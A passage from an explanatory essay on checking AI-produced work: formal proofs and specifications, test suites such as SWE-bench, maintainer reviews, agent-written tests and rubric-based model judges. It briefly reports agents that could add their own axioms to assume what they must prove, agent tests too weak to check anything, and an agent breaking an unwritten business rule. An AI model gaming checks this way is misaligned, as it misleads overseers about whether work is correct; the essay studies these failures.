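Whole repositories remain harder. The 43 in Vero contain 2,705 specifications, and a repository counts as solved only if the agent proves all of its specifications. No agent solved all 43, and ten repositories were not solved by any agent. Ye and colleagues found that agents tended to work on each specification separately, although proofs at this scale need a shared library of intermediate results. Agents did better where they could replace an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specification. The rules allow this, but the new code may be slower if the original author chose the harder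 algorithm for its speed.

A checker also has to be protected from the system it is checking. An agent that can add its own axioms can assume the result it was supposed to prove. The Vero grader therefore accepts only axioms from an approved list, and screens for code whose behavior when run differs from its meaning in the logic.

### Whether a specification matches what people meant

The quality of CLEVER's specifications matters more for this subject than its success rates. Its tasks come from a well-known set of short programming exercises, and each has an English description and a formal specification written by a person. Sosso and colleagues concluded that the human specification was arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 tasks. They sent their findings to the CLEVER team, who reviewed each one and accepted them all. An earlier study using automated tests had flagged only 18 tasks.

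People who knew they were writing specifications for a verification benchmark got about half of them wrong, even though the exercises were small and came with English descriptions. Their specifications tended to be too permissive, for instance by leaving the program's behaviour open for some inputs, so an incorrect program could still be proved to meet them.

The machine-written specifications looked better. Over several runs, the agent running Claude Opus 4.6 produced valid specifications for 159 of the 161 tasks. A specification counted as valid if an agent judged it to be a reasonable reading of the English. Although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work, the agent's judgment is weaker evidence than the errors that CLEVER's own team confirmed.

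CLEVER uses a stricter check that requires a proof that the machine's specification is equivalent to the human's. On the 80 tasks where the human specification was sound, Claude's first two runs gave valid specifications for 77, but it could prove only 61 equivalent to the human version. Often the English description allowed more than one reading, and Claude and the human writer had chosen different ones. The researchers then asked Claude to write out every admissible reading for 105 still-unmatched tasks. It produced 290 candidates, and 15 were equivalent to the human specification.

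A proof cannot establish which of two reasonable readings a user intended. The equivalence check can also pass wrongly, because any two specifications that no program could satisfy are logically equivalent.

Vero lets agents submit formal proofs that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference code is wrong, and this exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This is a good safeguard against contradictions, but it wouldn't catch the sorting specification that allows an empty list as output, because that specification can be satisfied even though it isn't what anyone wanted.

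### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics should be the best case for this kind of checking because a theorem is already a precise statement. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results from an unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company has also published Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and will add more.

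If Lean accepts a proof that rests only on the usual axioms, a mathematician no longer has to look for a faulty step, which saves a lot of work when the proof runs to a hundred pages. The mathematician still has to read the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

This reading is necessary because a small mistake in a formal statement can change what is being proved. Goldbach's conjecture, which went unproved for centuries after Goldbach proposed it, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A formal version that accidentally omitted the word "prime" would have a one-line proof, which Lean would accept. Real mistakes are subtler. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. Results in advanced fields may need long chains of definitions, and an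 error in any of them can make the formal version of a famous problem easy to prove.

Who wrote the formal statement also matters. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of an earlier release in which the same model found the arguments and put them into Lean. The checker is just as reliable in that case, but readers have even more reason to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

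Not every manuscript has a Lean version. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some of those without one could contain errors. The mathematicians who advised the company on the release have not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Lean also can't check whether a result is new, credits earlier work properly or was worth proving.

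The release is impressive evidence of the model's competence, but it is hard to quantify. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant, so the 372 families are not a count of the problems solved and can't be used to calculate a success rate. However, a user who accepts only Lean-checked answers may not need the success rate much. A weak model would waste the user's time with failed attempts, but Lean would reject its invalid proofs.

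### Specifications about the physical world

Sorting and number theory have the advantage that everything in the specification is already a mathematical object. Leveson's chemical reactor, which Shaw retells, shows what happens when it isn't. The requirement was to leave all "controlled variables" as they were after a fault. If the fault occurs at time $t_0$, the programmers' reading was

$$\text{valve}(t) = \text{valve}(t_0) \quad \text{for all } t > t_0,$$

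whereas the engineers meant something closer to

$$\text{temperature}(t) \approx \text{temperature}(t_0) \quad \text{for all } t > t_0,$$

and likewise for the pressure.

Writing the requirement in symbols would have helped by forcing somebody to choose between "valve" and "temperature", and an engineer might have noticed the wrong choice. But only the programmers' version can be proved from the code alone. The code doesn't determine how hot the reactor gets, so a proof of the engineers' version would also need equations for the effect of the catalyst on the reaction, and it would be only as good as those equations.

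Some requirements are hard to specify even this way. Take the rule "If there is a pedestrian ahead, brake." Engineers can define braking precisely, but nobody has a formula that takes the pixels of a camera image and is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. The formula would have to include someone in a wheelchair and a child in a dinosaur costume, but exclude a person on a billboard. Almost anyone can sort these cases at a glance, using tacit knowledge that the safety requirement depends on.

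In VNN-COMP problems, researchers usually work around the missing definition by starting from a photograph that a person has labelled and proving that small changes to it don't change the network's label. The person's judgement replaces the definition only for that photograph and close variants of it. In another benchmark, one network generates road images with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks that the estimate agrees with the requested distance. The proof can succeed even if both networks make the same error about distance.

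### The proposal for "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers nevertheless think that AI safety should rely heavily on proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose building systems around three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the world model describes. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of an accident.

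For the reactor, the world model would contain the equations for catalyst and heat, and the specification would be a maximum temperature. A controller that froze the valve open would fail the check, although it met the programmers' specification.

Small systems with this structure already exist. One VNN-COMP benchmark combines a controller, a safety condition and the physics of a control task in a single network, and requires a proof that covers every state within set limits. Its networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and two to six numbers describe the state. Another benchmark, for the drone in the table above, models the physics with a small neural network trained to approximate how a drone flies. The proof therefore establishes that the approximate drone is stable. Applying the result to the real drone also requires showing that the two are similar enough.

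This is a small-scale version of the main objection to the proposal. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world, and that nobody can model the most serious threats in enough detail. Writing equations for a reactor is much easier than writing them for everything that might follow from an AI system's advice to a biologist. The safety specification is also difficult to write, because "harm" is much harder to define than "pedestrian".

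Supporters have several answers. The world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee holds across a range of possible worlds. AI systems can do much of the modelling and proof-writing, leaving people to audit the results. Developers also don't need to verify the large network that proposes actions, because a smaller component, often called a gatekeeper, can block any action that lacks a valid proof. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up this approach in a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led.

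The supporters were counting on AI to make proofs easy to produce, and benchmarks since then show that this has largely happened for short programs. The audit of CLEVER counts against them, because it found people failing to write correct specifications even for small exercises that didn't involve modelling the physical world. The gatekeeper seems most promising in fields such as process control and power grids, where engineers already have good equations and know from long experience where those equations fail.

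Even there, a guarantee of safety doesn't guarantee competence. A controller that kept the reactor's catalyst valve permanently shut might easily satisfy the temperature limit, but the plant would produce nothing.

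## Automated tests of finished work

Programmers usually test a program on a few inputs rather than prove that it is right for every input. Much of the published evidence about AI coding ability comes from such tests.

### How a test suite grades a code change

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, consists of problems that people reported and programmers fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system receives the text of the report (the "issue") and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It then writes a change to the code, called a patch, without seeing the tests that will grade it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of hidden tests:

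- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests already pass on the old code and should go on passing, which shows that the patch hasn't broken what they cover.

A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets.

Suppose a function that averages a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty, and the fix requested in the issue is to return None, Python's marker for a missing value. The fail-to-pass test checks that the function returns None for an empty list, and the pass-to-pass test checks that it returns 3 for [2, 4]. A patch that always returns None fails the pass-to-pass test. But a patch that averages lists of exactly two numbers and returns None for all others passes both tests, even though it breaks the function for almost everyone who uses it.

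The tests could also reject good work. For example, if the original programmer wrote a helper function called `is_empty` and a hidden test calls it by name, a patch that fixes the crash without this helper will fail.

| | Good patch | Bad patch |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | Correct pass: returns None for an empty list and the true average otherwise | False pass: returns None unless the list has exactly two numbers |
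| Tests fail | False fail: works, but has no helper called `is_empty` | Correct fail: always returns None |

Counting these errors requires a standard for good patches other than the tests, and the count depends on which standard is used. For example, a patch that works but is unreadable is a false pass only by the maintainer's standard.

Most of the measurements concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the originals. The research organisation Epoch AI runs this benchmark independently and, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history so that a model can't look up the human fix.

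### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

In March 2026, METR published a study comparing these tests with maintainers' verdicts. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written by GPT-5 and four Claude models. The study covered 95 issues, about a fifth of the benchmark. METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects and asked the maintainers to accept each one or request changes, much as they normally would.

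The maintainers were not told who had written each patch. METR had mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged (accepted into the main code) months or years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, but rated them on average as about 90 percent of the way to acceptable, so many of the refusals were probably over details on which maintainers differ. The blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might remember an old patch or recognise the style of AI-written code.

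Reviewers who turn down a third of the patches their projects once accepted will presumably turn down some good AI patches too. METR allows for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of issues with an acceptable patch}}{0.68}$$

If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34 percent of the issues, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50 percent. All the human patches pass the tests, so the test scores need no adjustment. If the same model passes the tests on 60 percent of the issues, the gap between its test pass rate and its maintainer acceptance rate is 26 percentage points before the adjustment and 10 after it.

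For the five real models, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 percent of the issues and satisfied the maintainers on about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the 24-point gap because it leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline uses only 47 human patches, so their true acceptance rate could easily be 55 or 80 percent, which would make the gap about 16 or 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Still, the true gap is unlikely to be zero.

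The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some patches didn't properly fix the issue, and some fixed it but broke other code. These are false passes even if the only standard is that the code works, and more thorough tests could have caught them. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Tests that only compare outputs can't catch these problems, because the outputs are correct.

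The reasons patches fell short changed as models improved. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was about 50 minutes according to the tests and 8 minutes according to the maintainers. The exact values are uncertain because most of the benchmark's tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

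METR does not claim to have found a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises after a reviewer comments. Better instructions might also remove many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally run, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations have followed, so the present gap could be quite different.

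The study improved on a smaller one from August 2025, in which METR used 18 tasks from two repositories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time, give or take 19 points (METR, 2025). METR's staff reviewed some of the passing work and judged none of it ready to merge. They had no human baseline and knew which patches were AI-written. The tasks were also much bigger, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. This may partly explain why the earlier result was so much worse.

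### Faults in the benchmarks

OpenAI looked for tests that reject correct work, whereas METR mainly looked for false passes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4 percent of the audited problems had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5 percent the tests required particular details of the code, in 18.8 percent they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

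These are percentages of the problems that a strong model found hard, and the audit did not examine the other 362. The percentages come to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10 percent, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

False fails were much rarer in METR's study. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Neither sample was random, and the difference in how they were selected probably explains much of the disagreement. METR's failing patches came from ordinary runs, in which models make plenty of real mistakes. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and any model will fail a problem whose test is impossible to pass. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, and faulty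 tests cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later it audited that benchmark too. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers separately judged it. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

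If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 percent must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some have tests that are too easy. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or learned it in training, since OpenAI's February audit found that models could recall some SWE-bench fixes word for word.

OpenAI sorts the faults into four categories. The last column below adds where each can come from.

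| Fault | Usual error | Possible origin |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests, which demand details of the code that the prompt doesn't specify | False fail | A project convention, or an arbitrary choice by the original programmer |
| Underspecified prompt, which omits something the tests demand | False fail | An understanding among the project's members, or careless copying |
| Low-coverage tests, which check only part of the request | False pass | An oversight, or a rule nobody wrote down |
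| Misleading prompt, which points to the wrong behaviour | False fail | A mistake |

OpenAI's two detailed examples are plain mistakes. In one, from the code checker pylint, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The original programmer invented that name while writing the fix, and the issue never mentions it, so even someone experienced with pylint would not know to use it. In the other, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original fix dealt with three separate bugs in one function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but its tests cover all three. The requirements for the other two were written in two other issues.

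Unstated conventions matter more when contributors and maintainers settled a requirement in a long discussion and the issue text records only the start. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project's code so they could distinguish such cases. A task was fair if nearby code or the project's habits made the requirement clear. Projects expect roughly the same of newcomers, who have to learn many conventions by reading.

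Low coverage is the hardest of the four to detect, because a task that wrongly passes bad work doesn't produce a suspicious failure. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review. Neither review included the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

Sometimes the missing test depends on a rule that experts know but nobody has written down. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) discusses patches that follow the instructions, match the local style and pass every test, but still break a business rule. For example, an agent might fix a stuck order by paying for it with the customer's store credit, although everyone in the accounts department knows to ask the customer first. The paper proposes saving each such patch as a counterexample, along with the expert's reason for rejecting it, so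 that the project can reject the same repair next time. This puts the rule in writing, but only after a patch has broken it and an expert has noticed.

### Tests that agents write themselves

Coding agents also write tests, and a patch that arrives with its own passing tests can look better checked than it is. A test checks something only if it has a good oracle. A test that calls the averaging function on [2, 4] and ignores the result will pass even if the function returns 7.

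In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files that five coding agents had made in public projects, mostly in the first half of 2025. They searched the added lines for assertions and found that 80.2 percent of the changes had none or only weak ones, such as a check that the function returned something. That figure probably makes the agents look worse than they were, because the existing files they changed may already have contained good assertions. Among newly created files, which had no earlier assertions, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18 percent for OpenAI Codex to 67 percent for Claude Code. The study has no human comparison group. It also counts any assertion that compares the output with a specific value as strong, even if the value is wrong.

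A simple way to check a new test is to run it on the old code. If it passes there too, it can't show that the patch fixed anything. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this check on merged patches that were meant to make software faster. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests would run on the old code, the old code passed. One test required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds, but the old version took only about 0.04 milliseconds, so the test would have caught a slowdown only if the function had become more than 2,000 times slower.

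A test that passes on the old code isn't always defective. A patch for speed should leave the program's answers unchanged, so a test of those answers should pass both before and after the patch, though it provides no evidence of a speed-up. When Qi and colleagues measured 30 merged performance patches, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the code slower. They also generated new tests, which showed that 14 of the patches had changed the program's behaviour in ways the descriptions didn't mention. One patch sped up a lookup but stopped it from finding items added in descending order. The researchers chose small patches that were easy to run, so these proportions may not hold for other performance fixes, let alone ordinary bug fixes.

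Even a test with a strong assertion can contain the same mistake as the patch. If an agent wrongly decides that the average of an empty list should be 0, it may write code that returns 0 and a test that expects 0. The review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which a tool wrote tests for 449 tasks. Among the first patches that passed these tests, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o failed the benchmark's hidden tests. According to the review, once an agent has used a test to revise its patch, passing that test is no longer independent evidence that the patch is correct.

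*Done, But Still Working* (2026) reports similar numbers for agents that test their own work. Among runs of one common agent program in which the patch passed a test the agent had chosen, 25 to 34 percent of the patches failed the hidden tests. Choosing the right tests helped somewhat. In 893 runs of a small Qwen model, patches passed the hidden tests 72 percent of the time if the agent had run the file or module containing those tests, and 60 percent if it had run only a script of its own. The hidden tests have faults too, so some of the patches that failed them may have been good.

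### Checks that don't need the right answer

The tests so far depend on somebody knowing the correct output for each input. Three other techniques need less.

*Property-based testing* checks a program's outputs for a property that every correct output must have, so the tester doesn't need to work out the correct output for each input. A computer generates hundreds or thousands of inputs and checks the property on each. For example, a program might shorten text by replacing each run of a letter with the letter and a count, so that "aaab" becomes "a3b1". The property is that expanding the shortened text gives back the original.

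A generator that includes digits will soon find a bug. The text "a1" contains one "a" and one "1", so the program encodes it as "a111", then expands that into 111 copies of "a". A person writing examples by hand could easily have used only letters and missed the bug.

The property has the same form as the statement in a formal proof, but the computer checks it on a sample of inputs instead of all of them. If a bug affects one input in a million, a test with a thousand random inputs has about a one in a thousand chance of finding it. Like the sorting specification that allowed an empty list, the property is also incomplete, because a program that returns every text unchanged satisfies it without saving any space.

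*Metamorphic testing* compares the outputs for two related inputs, which is useful when nobody knows the right output for either. For instance, closing a road should never make a route planner's shortest route shorter. A tester can check this on a map of a whole country without knowing the correct distances.

The melanoma system that surgical ink misled would have been a good candidate for this kind of test. A tester could take photographs of moles, add ink marks digitally and check that the diagnosis stays the same. The test works even on photographs that no dermatologist has diagnosed. It also suits tacit knowledge rather well, because people can often name a change that shouldn't matter even if they can't fully describe what does matter. But like the proofs of robustness to small changes, it can't establish that the diagnoses are right.

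*Mutation testing* checks the tests. A tool makes a small deliberate error in the code, called a mutant, and runs the tests to see whether any fail. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and its tests try orders of £20 and £80. The tool changes "50 or more" to "more than 50". Both tests still pass, so the mutant survives, and the programmer learns that a test for an order of exactly £50 is missing. A test without assertions would catch hardly any mutants except those that crash the program.

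Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, used this technique on tests that 18 recent models had added to successful patches for SWE-bench Verified. They introduced 1,962 errors into the patched code. The agents' tests caught 68.1 percent of them, the benchmark's own tests caught 77.1 percent, and the older tests in the same files caught 45.6 percent. The agents' tests also caught 102 errors that the benchmark's tests missed.

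This result is much more encouraging than Banik and colleagues' finding that 80 percent of changes were weak. The models are newer, and the measure is better because it runs the tests instead of searching them for assertions. However, the patches had already passed the benchmark's tests, so the agents had mostly understood the task. If an agent wrongly returns 0 as the average of an empty list and writes a test that expects 0, the test will catch any mutant that returns something else, including the correct answer. Mutation testing measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in the code, not whether the original code was correct. The agents also rarely checked their tests against the bug. A test failed before the fix and passed after it in only 8.7 percent of the patches that edited tests.

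Goel and colleagues also tried removing each block of code from the human developers' original fixes. For a third of the blocks, removal caused none of the benchmark's tests to fail. But when the researchers tried new inputs, removing those blocks changed the program's behaviour in 84 percent of cases. So the tests leave much of the developers' work unchecked, even on problems that engineers had reviewed and approved.

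Testing more inputs and checking better properties can narrow that gap, since each of those blocks has an effect that some test could detect. They won't help with the patches that METR's maintainers rejected as verbose, because those patches may give the right output for every input.

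## Rubrics and written principles, and what they leave out

The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR gave a main reason for each rejection. Experts who can give reasons after seeing a piece of work can presumably write some of them down in advance, as criteria for someone else to apply. A list of such criteria is a *rubric*. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and AI developers now use them to grade work that has no single right answer. The grader is often another language model, called a *model judge*.

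### Turning a maintainer's standard into criteria

FrontierCode is a coding benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 maintainers, drawn from 36 open-source projects, wrote its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. They wanted criteria strict enough that a maintainer would really merge any patch that met them. For each task, the maintainer decided what a good patch would have to do and how to check it:

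| What the maintainer wants | Check |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Hidden tests. If many solutions are possible, a language model first adapts the tests to the patch's function names and wording |
| It breaks nothing and builds cleanly | The project's own build and style commands |
| Its new tests are meaningful | Run them on the old code, where they should fail |
| It changes only what it needs to | Limits on which files and how many lines it changes |
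| It is readable and follows the project's conventions | A language model compares the patch with a written criterion |

Most of these are ordinary tests or similar to them. The last row covers the complaints METR's maintainers made about code that worked.

The maintainer then gives each criterion a weight and decides whether it is a *blocker*, meaning that failing it would rule out a merge. In its simplest form, the score is

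$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the patch fails any blocker} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\text{total weight of the criteria it meets}}{\text{total weight of all criteria}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A rubric for the function that averages a list might look like this:

| Criterion | Blocker | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Returns None for an empty list and the true average otherwise | Yes | 5 |
| Existing tests still pass | Yes | 2 |
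| The new test fails on the old code | No | 2 |
| Names follow the project's conventions | No | 1 |

A patch with one badly named variable scores 9 out of 10. A patch that meets every criterion except the second scores 0, although adding up the weights would have given it 8.

One of the real tasks comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The task is to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and to use it throughout the codebase. For warnings that run to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error stream. Users would see the same text either way, so no test of the output could detect the difference. But the maintainer made this a blocker. If somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go to the file.

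This is a good reason, and the maintainer could state it. But the task description asked for the function wherever the code prints "warning:" followed by a message, and a programmer could fairly take that to mean only the first line. FrontierCode deliberately includes unstated requirements to test whether an agent can infer what a maintainer would want. As in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, someone then has to judge whether the code made each requirement clear enough.

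Cognition's newer *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) goes further in this direction by adding "thoroughness" criteria, which cover things an agent should infer from the request and the code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, a thorough agent would fix both. Cognition contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose instructions even state that the new code must be at least 5,000 times faster than the old.

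| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These are average scores, not the share of patches a maintainer would merge. No patch can score above 100 percent, so Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5 percent of its runs on version 2.0, and probably in more. The four models' scores spanned about 10 points on the old version and 28 on the new one. The stricter criteria may explain some of the wider spread, but the new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89 percent more lines.

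Rubrics, like tests, can pass bad work and fail good work, and FrontierCode checked for both errors. Each task's writer tried, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, to get a passing score with bad work, then wrote a valid solution unlike the expected one to see whether the rubric rejected it. The writer also had to write four solutions of different quality to check that their scores were spread out and in the right order.

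The result may be stricter than real projects. In 80 percent of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, in many cases because reviewers had found subtle faults in the merged code. METR's maintainers would have sent back about a third of the human patches their projects had accepted, so a carefully written standard may well be higher than the one people usually apply.

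The evidence that the rubrics are accurate comes from the company that wrote them. Lu and colleagues claim an 81 percent improvement over other benchmarks, but call it a reduction in false positives in one place and in all misclassifications in another. Epoch AI labels its *FrontierCode 1.1* page "Not enough info" and takes the results from Cognition's leaderboard. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to check the rubrics. A convincing test would be to show passing patches to a second maintainer of the same project who hadn't seen the rubric, and count how many they would merge.

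### Does a model judge mark as a physician would?

Medicine has more published evidence about the marking itself. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, a language model answers questions in thousands of medical conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each rubric item has a criterion, a point value that can be negative, and a mark for whether the reply met the criterion.

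Suppose a man describes chest pain spreading to his arm. A rubric might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining why the symptoms could be serious and 5 for asking about his medical history. A reply that met every criterion except the first would get 10 points out of 20. If the rubric treated that criterion as a blocker, as a FrontierCode rubric might, the reply would get zero. Most physicians would probably prefer the zero, so a rubric can contain all the right criteria and still combine them badly.

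The model judge reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and decides whether the reply meets that criterion. *Health-SCORE* (2026) notes that the judge doesn't define the criteria. The same paper summarises OpenAI's check of the judge, GPT-4.1, on 60,896 examples that physicians had also marked. The judge agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven themes, and it never ranked in the bottom third.

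A judge's rate of agreement with physicians can be misleading when most criteria are met. Suppose physicians mark 90 criteria as met and 10 as not met. A judge that always answers "met" agrees with them 90 percent of the time but misses all 10 unmet criteria. *MAM-AI* (2026), about a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, therefore compared five candidate judges on 6,853 physician-marked items and looked separately at the criteria that physicians had marked as not met.

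Another remedy is a statistic called macro-F1. For each of the two answers, F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct uses}}{2 \times \text{correct uses} + \text{wrong uses} + \text{missed uses}},$$

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The judge that always answers "met" gets $180/190 \approx 0.95$ for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, reports this statistic for 82,500 rubric decisions made by two groups of physicians. A small general-purpose model averaged 0.777 against the two groups, and a model trained as a judge averaged 0.826. The trained judge agreed better with the first group, most of whom were still in training (0.844), than with the second, most of whom were fully qualified (0.808). Both models had the same written criteria, so the trained judge presumably did better because it had learned how physicians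 apply them, which is consistent with Wittgenstein's point that a rule doesn't contain the skill of applying it.

Judges also agree with physicians more on some criteria than on others. *MedRealMM* (2026), which covers online consultations in China, measures agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Agreement between GPT-5 and a panel of physicians was 0.920 for criteria that describe faults and 0.768 for criteria that describe merits. The physicians were more willing than GPT-5 to give credit for merits. It may be easier to agree on whether a reply contains a dangerous suggestion than on whether it explains something well enough.

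This evidence suggests that a good model judge can apply a written medical criterion about as consistently as physicians do, but it doesn't show that meeting all the criteria makes for good advice. A reply could meet every criterion but not mention calling an ambulance until its eighth paragraph, and the judge and the physicians could agree on every mark without anybody noticing the problem. Finding such omissions requires comparing the rubric's scores with people's judgments of the whole reply.

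### Principles for a model's behaviour

AI companies also write down how their models should behave in general. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out, among other things, whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company rewrote in 2026, contains more explanation of the reasons behind its principles and leaves more to the model's judgement, so it is closer to a thick rule. In both documents, principles can conflict, such as when a novelist wants a realistic poisoning scene. One way to test whether a document settles a case like this is to give several people or models the document and some candidate replies, and ask which replies comply. If careful readers disagree, the document alone can't determine whether a model behaved correctly. If they agree, that may be because they already shared the same views. To check this, a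 second group can choose the best reply without seeing the document. The document adds something only if its readers agree more than the second group does, or agree on a different answer.

### Comparing written criteria with a trained model

The software tasks that Spangher and colleagues studied belong to a much larger comparison of written criteria with whole verdicts. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements from seven fields: mathematics, software, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. From these they made 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting whether a conference accepted a paper. People had already made the judgements in the course of their work or reading, so nobody had to rate anything for the study. But most of the 317 million judgements are reactions to news posts on social media (about 219 million) or upvotes for jokes (about 76 million).

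For each task they built three predictors:

- The first uses only programs. For a code change, a program might count the tests that failed before the change and pass after it.
- The second adds written criteria, which a language model applies. For a code change, these include whether it has a single purpose and whether its message explains what changed and why.
- The third, which they call the full model, is a language model trained on the texts and the verdicts, with the criterion scores attached.

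The *verifiability gap* is how much the second predictor improves on the first, and the *articulability gap* is how much the third improves on the second.

They measured each predictor by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen text that people preferred gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text that they didn't. Suppose two accepted papers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two rejected papers score 0.6 and 0.2. The accepted paper scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of an accepted and a rejected paper, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1.

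Because guessing already earns 0.5, they compare only what lies above it:

$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\text{AUC of programs and rubrics} - 0.5}{\text{AUC of full model} - 0.5}$$

One task was to predict which stories readers upvoted on a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. The programs and rubrics reached 0.665 and the full model reached 0.792, so the articulated share is

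$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} = \frac{0.165}{0.292} \approx 57\%.$$

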